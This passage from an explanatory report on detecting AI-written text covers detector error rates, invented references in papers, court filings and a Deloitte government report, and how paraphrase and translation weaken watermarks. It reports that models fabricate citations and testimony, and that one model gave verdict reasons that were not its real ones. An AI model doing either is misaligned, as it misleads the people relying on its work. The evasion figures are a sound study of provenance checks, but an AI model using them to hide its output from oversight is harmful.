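Those detectors are now out of date, and detector companies report much smaller differences. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than 300 words. Pangram says an earlier version of its detector had a false positive rate of 0.032 per cent on non-native English, about three times its general rate of 0.01 per cent, though both rates are very low.

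Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 free detectors on manuscripts that non-native researchers had sent to Wordvice, an editing company where one of the three works. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, before chatbots could have had much influence, the false positive rate ranged from 0.0 per cent for Binoculars to 100 per cent for a simple measure of predictability. Revision by a native speaker lowered the rate from 16.7 to 7.6 per cent for MAGE but raised it from 25.2 to 31.6 per cent for Fast-DetectGPT.

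Park and colleagues did not test commercial detectors or compare the writers in their study with native speakers, so their figures do not measure bias directly. The figures show that the choice of detector can make a large difference to an honest author. The 2023 results are weak evidence against Pangram today, and a lecturer cannot justify using a free online detector by citing Pangram's results. Researchers have studied other groups less. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* mentions only anecdotal evidence that people and detectors mistake autistic writing for AI.

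An accused writer also gets little evidence to respond to. A plagiarism checker can show the source that a student copied, but a trained detector usually gives only a label and a score. A general-purpose model will give reasons, but they may not be the real reasons for its verdict. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes gave a date from before chatbots existed as proof that a text was human. When Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts on the prose changed, no more than when they asked the same question twice.

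Dao and colleagues point out that no trained detector has a guaranteed false positive rate. As with the calibrated SynthID detector, the developer can only count mistakes on sample texts and hope that later texts are similar. Pangram's rate of 0.0041 per cent was measured this way. If these rates held everywhere, Pangram would wrongly flag about 4 of every 100,000 human-written essays, and GPTZero, at its 2025 rate of 0.7 per cent, would wrongly flag about 700.

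*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that Pangram 4.1's developers, in their documentation, exclude AI translations and reference sections from what they claim to cover, and warn about errors in text extracted from PDFs. An editor who uploads a whole PDF may therefore be submitting both an excluded bibliography and text with extraction errors.

### Readers who know the style

People can learn to recognise AI writing too. In a 2025 study, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer asked people which of 300 articles were AI-written. The majority vote of five people who often used chatbots for their own writing was wrong about only one article. People who rarely used chatbots did little better than guessing. The experienced readers noticed stock vocabulary, formulaic structure and an even, formal tone.

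The study had only five readers, and the AI models it used are now old. A reader who learned to spot ChatGPT by its 2024 habits may well struggle with a new model, as an outdated detector would. The result for a majority of five readers also may not hold for one confident colleague. Jabarian and Imas consider expert reading too slow for the amount of text institutions need to screen, but a journal with a single suspicious paper could ask several experienced readers to judge it separately and give their reasons.

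## Do invented references show that nobody checked?

An invented reference, meaning a citation of a work that does not exist, is evidence about whether anyone checked the text, regardless of who or what wrote it. A detector or an experienced reader can at best show that a machine wrote the text.

In December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court ruled on *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which the lawyer's brief cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist and that she had not checked enough, but she could not explain how they got into the brief. She denied using generative AI to write that section. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the court did not determine where the cases came from. It still removed them from the brief, along with the arguments that relied on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel, because lawyers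 must verify their authorities whether or not they use AI.

The court didn't need to know whether AI was used, because anyone who looked for the source would have noticed it was missing. A careful check removes an invented reference but not a watermark, so invented references should be much more common in unchecked texts than in checked ones.

An invented reference shows only that nobody checked that reference in its final form. The other references may be fine. The author may even have read the right article, written a rough note of it, and asked a chatbot to format the bibliography, and the chatbot then changed the title and added two co-authors. The exception is a dishonest author who makes up a source knowingly, which is usually worse than failing to check.

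### How a model invents a source

References are easy for a language model to imitate because they follow a regular pattern. The model writes a reference token by token, like any other text, and without a search tool it can't look up whether the work exists. If thousands of documents in its training data cite a paper, the correct title is by far the most likely continuation. On an obscure subject, the model may have learned only who works in the field, which journals they publish in and what their titles sound like. It can then combine a likely author, journal and title into a reference to an article that doesn't exist.

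Early chatbots often invented references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a study by Walters and Wilder, who had two OpenAI models write short literature reviews on 42 topics and then checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had invented 55 per cent of its references and GPT-4 18 per cent. Many of the invented references combined a real researcher's name with a fictitious title.

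Newer models still invent references when they have to rely on memory. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages from published papers and asked the models to supply it without web search. A program looked up each title in four indexes, and the team reviewed possible matches by hand. Across 24,518 responses, 55.4 per cent of the references matched no paper. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3 per cent.

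Models differed widely in how often they invented references. Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral, invented 98.4 per cent of its references. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2 per cent, but it declined to answer about half the time, and 21.3 per cent of the references it did give were invented. Claude Opus 4.6 most often got everything right, giving the correct title, identifier, journal, year and author list in 54.6 per cent of its responses.

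When the models did name a real paper with a working identifier, they nearly always got the journal right but got the author list right only about half the time. In the incorrect lists, the first author was usually right and the co-authors were made up. One would expect this from a system whose training data often cites a paper only as "Smith et al." and which has to fill in the other names.

These rates don't measure the share of invented references in finished documents. The test was hard because 50 of the 69 removed references were themselves invented, so those passages had no original source to recover. The prompts also required full bibliographic details, and chatbot users often have web search turned on.

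Retrieval lets a model search for a real record and copy it instead of composing one, which should prevent most outright inventions. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) report in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* that they could not get ChatGPT 5 to produce a completely fabricated citation, although its citations consistently had extra words, wrong authors and invalid DOIs (publishers' permanent identifiers for articles). But a model can still corrupt a record while processing search results, as *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study that found error rates of 17 to 33 per cent in legal research tools with retrieval. Those errors included wrong answers and misdescribed sources, so the share of invented cases must be lower.

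Training models with search tools may lead them to invent more references when the tools are missing. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a project on research-level mathematics, compared older and newer models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen families without internet access. The newer models cited far more works, so the number of fake references per answer rose in every comparison, even where the share of references that were fake did not. The project suggests that developers reward models for citing what they retrieve, and that the models keep citing when they cannot retrieve anything. That explanation is a conjecture, but one careless user of a 2026 model may still get a bibliography full of fake references while another, with search turned on, gets none.

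### Three audits of published papers

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) audited 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. Software extracted about 740,000 references from the PDFs, selected those that mentioned an ACL conference or the preprint server arXiv, and compared their titles with several databases. This left 4,104 suspicious references in 2,950 papers. The team checked these references by hand. They counted a reference as invented if they could find no such work, or if they found a similar one but at least two key details, such as the authors and page numbers, matched no reliable source.

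They confirmed at least one invented reference in each of 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the most recent meeting, 3.7 per cent of papers had at least one. The true number is probably higher because the software looked mainly for papers of the kinds these databases cover.

Nine in ten of the papers that the software flagged had no confirmed invented references. About 5 per cent of papers with a single suspicious reference had an invented one, compared with 61 per cent of those with four and all ten of those with nine or more. One unmatched title is therefore a reason to look further, while a cluster of them is fairly strong evidence of invention.

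Bienz and colleagues compared papers from four high-performance computing conferences in 2021, before ChatGPT, with those from 2025. Their software flagged any reference without a perfect match in online records, typically 5 to 10 per paper. For each one, they looked for typing errors, searched the web and, if that failed, checked the cited pages of the journal or proceedings. They ignored small mistakes and called a citation "mysterious" if its title did not exist at the cited location. They found none in the 2021 papers. In 2025 there were 38, spread over 13 of 353 papers. Some were rewordings of a real title, and others matched no real title.

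All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of generative AI, but no paper acknowledged using it for citations. One team declared using AI only for grammar, yet a link in its references contained ChatGPT's tag. Bienz and colleagues accept that they cannot prove an AI made any of the 38 references, but the contrast with 2021 makes AI the most likely cause of most of them. The cause hardly matters to the question of checking, because in each of the 13 papers, every author, reviewer and editor missed at least one source that was not where the paper said it was.

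The third audit gives reason for caution about the other two. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17 per cent of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. After a reader asked how the figures fitted together, he repeated the work using the papers' original source files instead of text extracted from PDFs. İlter (2026) withdraws the 17 per cent figure in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* and reports 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14 per cent.

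Most of the original "phantoms" were errors by the checking software. When it extracted text from a PDF, it often lost the space between a DOI and the words that followed, so it looked up a string like "10.1145/3544548.3581340.URLhttps", found nothing, and recorded the identifier as invented. It also treated fragments of tables as references. Of the 939 citations it had called phantoms, 652 were real works that the new audit verified automatically, and none was an invention. The software had also extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers, including three that together contained nine of the 13 invented references.

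Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. One cites a well-known 2023 paper on a method called Self-Refine with its correct arXiv number, but adds "with GPT-4" to the title and lists authors who did not write it. Anybody who clicks the link will reach a real paper and may not check the other details. Automatic matching by title and identifier classed only five of the 13 as suspicious. It classed the other eight as near matches, along with ordinary typing errors.

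| Audit | What the software passed on for human review | What the review confirmed | Papers with an invented reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | 4,104 references in 2,950 papers | At least one invention in each of 295 papers | 295 of 17,842 |
| Bienz and colleagues | Typically 5 to 10 references per paper | 38 references | 13 of 353 |
| İlter | 326 references | 13 references | 4 of 50 |
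| *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), on computing education | 464 references | 30 references | 14 |

In each audit that reported totals, human review cleared most of the references the software had flagged. A journal that rejected papers on the software's flags alone would mostly be rejecting them over references that were not invented. İlter's own verdicts also have a weakness, because he prepared them with help from Claude and no one else checked them independently.

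Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, tried to match 111 million references from four large collections of papers. They measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before language models, without judging individual references. The excess-vocabulary method estimates AI use by the same reasoning. Formatting faults and unindexed works existed before 2023, so subtracting the baseline removes their effect, provided they did not become more common for some other reason. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39 per cent of references on arXiv and 1.91 per cent on SSRN, a social science server. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

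They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to journal publication. An estimated 85.3 per cent of the invented references remained in the published versions. Peer review evidently does not include looking up the references, so a paper's acceptance is little evidence that anyone checked them.

The studies disagree about whether a few papers contain most of the invented references. Eleven of the 13 in İlter's study came from two papers. But Zhao and colleagues found them spread across many papers, with a small proportion in each, and two-thirds of the affected papers in Sakai and colleagues' audit had only one or two suspicious references. Thirteen references are too few to establish a pattern, so the larger studies are a better guide. The typical affected paper is probably sound apart from one invented reference.

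### Court filings

Since 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin has kept a public database of decisions about AI-invented material in court. He includes cases in which a court has found or implied that somebody relied on such material. As an exception, he also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He distinguishes between invented authorities, false quotations and misdescriptions of real cases.

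The database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025). By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, examined 114 American cases and found that 90 per cent of the law firms involved were solo practices or small firms. In Canada, Law360 Canada counted 211 non-existent cases in 111 decisions between January 2024 and early March 2026, with only seven of those decisions from 2024.

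The number of new cases in Charlotin's database is falling. The database has 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. At that pace the fourth quarter would end at about 200, though late additions could raise the number. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. If that is right, a lawyer who files a chatbot's draft unread is less likely to be caught, because the cases in it are more likely to exist, and the fall does not mean lawyers check more.

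Opposing lawyers and judges find most of these inventions by looking the cases up. Opposing lawyers have a strong motive to check, and legal databases are fairly complete. Judges' own documents can contain inventions too. In July 2025, a party in a New Jersey case, *In re CorMedix*, wrote to the judge about errors in his opinion, including an invented case and several false quotations. The judge withdrew the opinion and later blamed an intern's use of ChatGPT.

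Invented references occasionally appear alongside a second trace. In the Israeli case *Zlatin v. Assayag*, a filing cited non-existent authorities and still contained the chatbot's advice to consult a lawyer. The citations showed that nobody had looked them up, and the leftover advice suggested that nobody had read the filing closely either.

Some lawyers argue that an invented case did no harm because real cases support the same point. The judge in *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case with four invented authorities, called such support "a stroke of pure luck". The legal claim may have been correct, but the lawyers had not done the research needed to know that.

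### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In July 2025 the Australian government published a 237-page report on the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that penalises jobseekers who do not meet the conditions of their benefits. The consultancy Deloitte wrote it for A$440,000. The report cited academic papers that do not exist and attributed words to a federal court judgment that do not appear in it, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday.

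Accounting Times reports that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, came across more than a dozen fabricated items attributed to his colleagues. He then alerted the press. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released papers in which a journalist asks about a book on welfare and the rule of law attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford. The report had cited the book with a publisher, a year and page numbers, so a reader from another field would have had no reason to doubt it.

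The department published a corrected version in October, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. Fortune (2025) reported that the corrected version disclosed the use of a language model and stated that the changes did not affect the findings. The findings may well be sound, but that would not show that anyone had checked the references. In a letter to the department that month, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". That admission is much better evidence than anything in the text, and Deloitte made it only after Rudge had found the false sources.

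According to HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*, Deloitte told the government that staff had used AI tools to summarise a legal case and to "complete and format citations". It accepted that the tools had probably contributed to the errors. If that is the full story, people wrote most of the report, and a test for machine-written prose might not have flagged it. AI may have damaged the references at the last stage, after any earlier check.

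According to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the report again in February 2026 to make further corrections.

### Missing sources with other explanations

A source may exist even if a reader cannot find it. Of the 326 references that İlter reviewed by hand, 226 were real scholarly works. Some had changed title since they were cited, 19 were missing from the indexes that the software searched, and 18 had damaged entries. Another 79 were blog posts, theses, technical reports and similar material, which academic indexes often leave out. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checking tools and found them useful for early warnings, but reported similar problems with incomplete records, limited coverage and faulty extraction.

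Dead links are a common example. A government web page from 2019 may have moved or disappeared since an author read it and correctly cited it in 2020. The examiner can look for an archived copy or for older works that cite the same page. If a title is misremembered or a year is wrong, searching for the authors and subject usually leads to the intended work. People made such mistakes long before chatbots, but the absence of mysterious citations in Bienz and colleagues' 2021 papers suggests that ordinary carelessness rarely produces a reference that matches no real work.

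Contaminated indexes are harder to deal with. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly from the 2024 ACL conference. No such paper exists, but other papers cite it. An author can import the entry into a reference manager without using a chatbot, so the invented reference is poor evidence of AI use, though it is still good evidence that the author never opened the source.

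Sometimes an invented reference leads to an actual document. One title in Bienz and colleagues' audit was not in the cited proceedings but appeared on ResearchGate, a site where researchers post their work. The document had empty figures and bullet points instead of paragraphs, and someone had uploaded it on the day of the citing paper's submission deadline. Anyone who only searched quickly for the title would have accepted the reference.

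### Unchecked text without an invented source

A real source may not support the claim it is cited for. The MAHA report cited missing studies and also described several real studies incorrectly. Sakai, Topaz and İlter did not test for this problem. Testing for it takes far longer than searching for a title, because somebody has to read and understand the source.

A Delaware case shows how a correction can leave such errors in place. In January 2026, the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd* told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with an AI tool without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The change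 removed the most obvious sign of a missing check.

Other inventions appear outside the reference list. In September 2026 New Mexico's highest court fined a defence lawyer, Stephen Aarons, and held him in contempt over a murder appeal brief he had prepared with ChatGPT. Scarcella (2026), in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, reports that the brief contained made-up police testimony and witnesses who did not exist. Exposing them required comparing the brief with the trial record, because looking up every case it cited would not have revealed them.

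Many unchecked texts will contain nothing invented. If a model invents 10 per cent of its references, each independently of the others, a filing with ten citations has about a 35 per cent chance of containing no invented case. At a rate of 1 per cent, the chance is about 90 per cent. Both chances are higher if inventions cluster in certain texts, as they do when a model knows little about a subject. A council report or a shareholder letter may have no references, in which case this trace cannot appear.

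## Which traces survive human editing?

Developers usually test a watermark or a detector on text as the model wrote it, but real documents change more before they reach a reader. A council officer may paste a chatbot's draft into a template, a colleague may correct the grammar, a manager may rewrite the summary, and the result may end up inside a longer report that people wrote, all without anyone having to check a fact.

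The table compares the main traces under six kinds of change. (M) marks an entry based mainly on measurement, and (R) marks one based on reasoning from how the trace works. Software made the changes in most of the measurements, so the results are only a rough guide to the effects of human editing.

| Change | Text watermark | Style, as a trained detector judges it | Credential or file metadata | Chatbot residue | Invented reference |
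|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying as plain text | Stays (R) | Stays (R) | Lost, unless invisible characters carry the credential (R) | Visible codes and phrases stay, but tags hidden behind links go (R) | Stays (R) |
| Proofreading | Mostly stays (R) | Mostly stays (R) | Credential fails its hash check, but ordinary metadata stays (R) | Remarks to the user usually go, but codes inside links may stay (R) | Usually stays (M) |
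| Scattered word changes | Weakens fast as the share of changed words grows (M) | Weakens, in one test more than watermarks did (M) | As for proofreading (R) | Stays unless a change happens to hit it (R) | Stays (R) |
| Rewriting by a person | Weakens, but a long text may keep enough (M) | Uncertain (R) | As for proofreading, and the recorded editing time grows (R) | Mostly goes (R) | Stays if the citation stays (R) |
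| Rewriting or translation by another model | Mostly lost (M) | An early detector missed most paraphrases (M), but the second model has its own style (R) | Usually lost with the old file (R) | Remarks usually go, but codes and link tags may stay (R) | Stays, and the model may damage other references (R) |
| Mixing into human text | Diluted if the detector scores the whole document (M) | Diluted in the same way (R) | Usually lost with the old file (R) | Stays (R) | Stays (R) |

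A watermark in the wording survives copying but not a complete rewrite. Ordinary file metadata can survive a complete rewrite of the text, but copying or converting the file easily destroys it, as 樊 (2026) points out in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a Chinese newspaper report on OpenAI's watermark.

### How changed words weaken a watermark

The passage in the earlier green-list example had 130 green tokens out of 200, which is 30 more than expected by chance and gives a z of 4.2. Suppose an editor changes 50 of the 200 tokens, scattered at random. The detector scores each token together with the one before it, so a score keeps its watermark only if both tokens are unchanged. The chance of that is 0.75², or about 56 per cent. Half of the remaining scores will be green by chance, so the surplus falls from 30 green tokens to about 17, and z falls to about 2.4.

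At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector requires 117 green tokens. The edited passage would have almost exactly that many on average, so it would have a roughly even chance of being flagged. Dao and colleagues' stricter rule requires about 129, and the passage would almost certainly fall short.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Li Chen and Kim apply the same calculation to a watermark that limits the model to certain groups of words at each step. If a share δ of the words changes, (1 − δ)² of the pairs of neighbouring words survive.

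Watermarks that use several earlier tokens are more fragile. If each token's score depends on four earlier tokens, all five must survive editing, with a probability of 0.75⁵, or about 24 per cent. The surplus then falls to about 7 green tokens and z to about 1.0, a value that roughly one in six unmarked passages would reach.

People rarely change words at random, though. If the editor rewrote one block of 50 tokens in the middle of the 200-token passage, only that block and the few tokens just after it would lose their watermark. z would still be above 3, whether the watermark depends on one earlier token or four. So a manager who rewrites one block of a summary does much less damage to the watermark than one who changes every fourth word, although both replace a quarter of the text.

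Watermarks also survive editing better in longer texts. A 2,000-token report with the same share of green tokens has a z of 13.4 before editing. Randomly changing a quarter of its tokens would still leave z at about 3.2, even if each token's score depended on four earlier tokens.

### What OpenAI measured

According to 樊, OpenAI tested textGrain on 400-token passages and detected the watermark in 92 per cent of the unedited ones. Detection fell to 66 per cent when synonyms replaced a tenth of the words, and to 17 per cent when they replaced a quarter. Rijo reports that OpenAI's target false positive rate was 1 per cent. A hit on a heavily edited passage is therefore still some evidence of a watermark, but most watermarked passages edited this much would go undetected.

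These figures roughly match the arithmetic for four earlier tokens, the number Dao and colleagues used when they rebuilt textGrain. If every passage started with an equally strong signal, detection would fall from 92 per cent to about 45 and then to about 7. OpenAI's results are better than that, probably because signal strength varies between passages, and a strongly marked passage can lose most of its signal and still stay above the threshold.

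Li Xiang, the first author of OpenAI's technical report on textGrain, told 樊 that the watermark mainly guards against people who paste a chatbot's text and publish it unchanged. It does poorly on text that somebody has carefully rewritten. Anthropic expects that some of its own watermark would probably survive light editing, but that a rewrite replacing every word would remove it. The company adds that whether such a rewrite is still AI-generated is debatable.

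Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee worked out in theory how much of a watermark has to survive. They treat an edited token as one with no connection to the key. Let ε be the share of positions that keep the watermark, n the length of the text, and Δ, as before, the typical chance that the model picks something other than its most likely word. As texts get longer,

- textGrain remains detectable if εΔ shrinks more slowly than 1/√n;
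- Gumbel-max remains detectable if ε√Δ shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

In a 10,000-token text where Δ is 0.04, about a quarter of the watermark would have to survive with textGrain and about a twentieth with Gumbel-max, ignoring constant factors. These figures are illustrative, because the theory doesn't give exact limits for individual documents. In text where many next tokens were plausible, the two methods need similar fractions of the watermark.

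Detectors may also get better at finding watermarks in edited text without any change to the watermark. For textGrain, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee propose a more elaborate test that uses the same token scores as the published detector and doesn't require knowing how much of the text was edited. In their theory, its rate of missed watermarks falls faster than the published detector's as the text gets longer.

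### Synonyms, paraphrase and translation

Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID*, tested SynthID-Text, the method behind the watermarks in Gemini and Claude. They used 200 marked and 200 unmarked passages of 200 tokens each, and a small model wrote the marked ones. For each kind of change they picked the threshold that gave the best balance of errors. The false positive rate therefore varies from test to test, and a detection rate means little without it:

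- **Unedited text:** the detector found every marked passage and flagged no unmarked ones.
- **Synonyms, at a nominal 30 per cent of words:** it found 98 per cent and wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent.
- **Synonyms, at a nominal 70 per cent:** it found 82 per cent and wrongly flagged 3.5 per cent.
- **Paraphrase by a program called Dipper:** it found about 90 per cent and wrongly flagged between 12.5 and 23 per cent, depending on the settings.
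- **Translation into Chinese and back:** it found 67.5 per cent and wrongly flagged 22.5 per cent.
- **Mixing with ten times as much human text:** it found 99.5 per cent and wrongly flagged 53 per cent.

The detector in the last result is almost useless, despite its high detection rate, because it also flags more than half of unmarked texts.

The synonym results look far better than OpenAI's. The model may explain part of the difference, because small models tend to be less certain about the next word, which leaves more room for a watermark to influence the choice. But the software probably also changed fewer words than the percentages suggest. It hid a chosen word and filled the gap with a language model's most likely candidate. As Han and colleagues describe the procedure, that candidate could be the original word. If 70 per cent of the words really had changed at random, at most 9 per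 cent of the scores would have survived, even if each score depended on only one earlier token. A detector would then be unlikely to find 82 per cent of the passages.

The paraphrases were mild as well. Han and colleagues set Dipper's level of vocabulary change to 5 and 10, on a scale up to 100. WaterPark, a larger comparison from 2025 by J. Liang and colleagues, used 40. It tested ten watermarks against twelve kinds of change. SynthID-Text's detection rate fell from 99.8 to 49.8 per cent after the Dipper paraphrase and to 23.2 per cent after translation. When ChatGPT paraphrased the text once, detection fell below 30 per cent for every method.

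WaterPark also shows how much detection depends on the model that wrote the text. Under the same change, the green-list detector found 85.8 per cent of watermarked texts from one model and 33.4 per cent from another. A company therefore can't give a single figure for how well its watermark survives paraphrasing.

Translating a Claude essay with another model removes most of Claude's watermark, and if that model has its own watermark, the translation carries that one instead. Han and colleagues also found that translating through Japanese left far fewer errors than translating through Chinese. They attribute such differences between languages mainly to the quality of the translation software.

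SynGuard adds a second signal that depends on the meaning of the preceding text. In its developers' tests, after the heaviest Dipper paraphrasing, it detected 90 per cent of marked passages and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of unmarked ones. SynthID-Text detected about as many but wrongly flagged 23 per cent. A watermark like SynGuard's would be better evidence of a text's provenance, but no better evidence that the text went unchecked.

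### A test against the standard for court evidence

Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, asked whether watermark evidence would satisfy an American federal court. They tested three open-source watermarks: the green-list method, a variant called Unigram in which the green list never changes, and a version of SynthID-Text. They generated 30 texts with each. Before any editing, the detectors missed 21 of the green-list texts, 25 of the Unigram texts and 24 of the SynthID texts.

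A small language model then paraphrased each text up to 15 times. Tamim and Khan kept the 846 paraphrases that changed enough of the wording while staying close to the original meaning. Where the detector had found the watermark in the original, it missed the watermark in all 141 paraphrases for the first two methods and in 58 of 59 for SynthID.

These results are narrower than the figure of 846 suggests. Only 200 of the paraphrases came from texts in which the detector had found the watermark before paraphrasing, and there were at most 20 such texts. Every original was only 50 tokens long, fewer than 40 words. The green-list detector required a z-score of 4. If half the vocabulary is green, a 50-token text needs 40 green tokens (80 per cent) to reach that score, while a 200-token text needs about 65 per cent. The short length alone could explain many of the misses, and a text that barely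 passes the threshold will usually fail after any paraphrase. A court can learn little from this study about a 20-page filing. Tamim and Khan also note that they used small models and could not test Google's own version of SynthID.

The 24 texts that the SynthID detector missed all fell into its "uncertain" band, between a hit and a clean result. The detector also wrongly flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased control texts, including a sentence that people use for typing tests. Paraphrasing raised the watermark score in 18.6 per cent of runs.

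Tamim and Khan then applied the *Daubert* test, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case. Its criteria are whether a method is testable, whether other experts have reviewed it, whether it has a known error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. They judged that all three watermarks pass on testability and review, fail on error rate and standards, and partly meet the criterion of general acceptance.

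The researchers devised a 60-point scale for forensic readiness. Unigram scored 40, the minimum for a conditional pass, although its detector had missed 25 of 30 watermarked texts. The researchers treat this as a warning against relying on point scores.

Their objection about error rates is stronger than their data. OpenAI's detector found 92 per cent of marked passages in one condition and 17 per cent in another, and the only difference was how many words had changed. An expert witness normally has only the final text, so doesn't know how much of it was edited or which detection rate applies. This matters most when the detector finds no watermark. A positive result is easier to defend, because the operator can calculate or measure how often unmarked text reaches the same score, and that rate doesn't depend on how marked text was edited.

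### Detectors that judge wording alone

*Synthetic Text Detection in the Age of Large Language Models* (Uchendu, 2026) compared six watermarks with two trained detectors, which need no key, on text from six sizes of an open model, Qwen2.5. The comparison included three methods of disguising who wrote a text. Neither kind of detector was best throughout. The trained detectors did better on short texts, where a watermark has little room to build up, while the watermarks held up better when software changed individual words.

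*Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text* (2023), by Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues, introduced the paraphrasing model Dipper and tested it on DetectGPT, a style detector that relies on how predictable a text is. With false alarms held at 1 per cent, paraphrasing reduced DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3 to 4.6 per cent. Current commercial detectors are much better on unedited text, and their developers train some of them on paraphrases, so these figures should not be applied to them.

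AI polishing of human text creates the opposite problem. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), Shoumik Saha and Soheil Feizi had models revise human writing to different degrees. Detectors often flagged text that a model had barely changed, and had difficulty distinguishing light polishing from heavy. A scientist who checks every claim and then asks a chatbot to smooth the English could therefore have the text flagged, although such light polishing would leave little or no watermark.

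There is less evidence about AI text that a person has edited. When Park and colleagues tested human-written manuscripts, a native speaker's revision lowered one detector's false positive rate and raised another's, so human editing may not always make a detector less likely to flag a text.

A provider's own records could avoid much of this difficulty, though only the provider can search them. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) treats logging as a separate approach, alongside watermarks, structural marks, metadata and trained detectors. If a provider keeps what its model wrote, it can search for a passage with the same meaning and compare the two versions to see what changed, which a watermark score can't show. Krishna and colleagues showed that such a search could find most Dipper paraphrases.

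### What is known about real editors

Researchers usually simulate editing because it is easy and repeatable. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026), for example, describes a method for finding the parts of a mixed text that still carry a watermark. The researchers use software to make several kinds of edit to watermarked text "to simulate human editing", then compare the result with the original to see which positions survived. This gives them an exact answer to test the method against, which they would not have for a real workplace document.

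Unlike these programs, human editors tend to leave names, quotations and technical phrases alone, concentrate on sentences they dislike, and move whole paragraphs. Moving a paragraph hardly affects a watermark, since only the paragraph's first few scores depend on the text before it. But an editor who tightens every sentence may damage the watermark more than a program that replaces a tenth of the words.

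In an early study from 2023, people rewrote watermarked text, and the watermark usually remained detectable if the text was long enough. After strong human paraphrasing, the detector needed an average of 800 tokens, or about 600 words, to find the watermark at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. Both people and machines tended to keep short phrases and sometimes longer fragments of the original, which still carried the watermark.

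That result is encouraging for long documents, but it is old. Watermarks that bias the model's probabilities, as the original green-list method does, can leave a stronger signal than methods that preserve those probabilities. Newer models may also have fewer close choices between words. A test with current models, current watermarks and professional editors would be more useful than another test of synonym substitution.

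The same 2023 study covered marked passages inside longer human documents. Scoring the whole document dilutes the signal from these passages, but detectors that search for short marked spans can recover some of it. Han and colleagues' 53 per cent false positive rate applies to a detector that averages over the whole text, so a local search might do better.

Some researchers want to detect the editing itself. In *Detecting Post-generation Edits to Watermarked LLM Outputs via Combinatorial Watermarking*, Xie, Siddeek and colleagues (2025) divide the vocabulary into groups and make the model follow a fixed pattern of groups as it writes. A break in the pattern shows roughly where somebody later changed the text. This could help a publisher find tampering, but it would mislead anyone looking for signs of a fact-check. In the bridge example, it would reveal only the reader who reworded the sentence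 without checking it.

Editing could still make a surviving watermark weak evidence that nobody checked the text, if people who check also reword more. Suppose 40 per cent of checked texts and 10 per cent of unchecked texts have a quarter of their words changed, and the rest stay as the model wrote them. At OpenAI's detection rates of 92 per cent for unchanged text and 17 per cent for reworded text, the detector would find the watermark in 62 per cent of the checked texts and about 85 per cent of the unchecked ones. It would be about 1.4 times as likely to find one in an unchecked text, which is very little evidence. If people who skip the check reword more, to hide their use of a chatbot, and the two shares are swapped, the ratio would be about 0.7 and a watermark would be slight evidence that somebody had checked. Both shares are invented, and measuring the real ones would take records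 of what people did with their drafts.

### Why invented references outlast rewording

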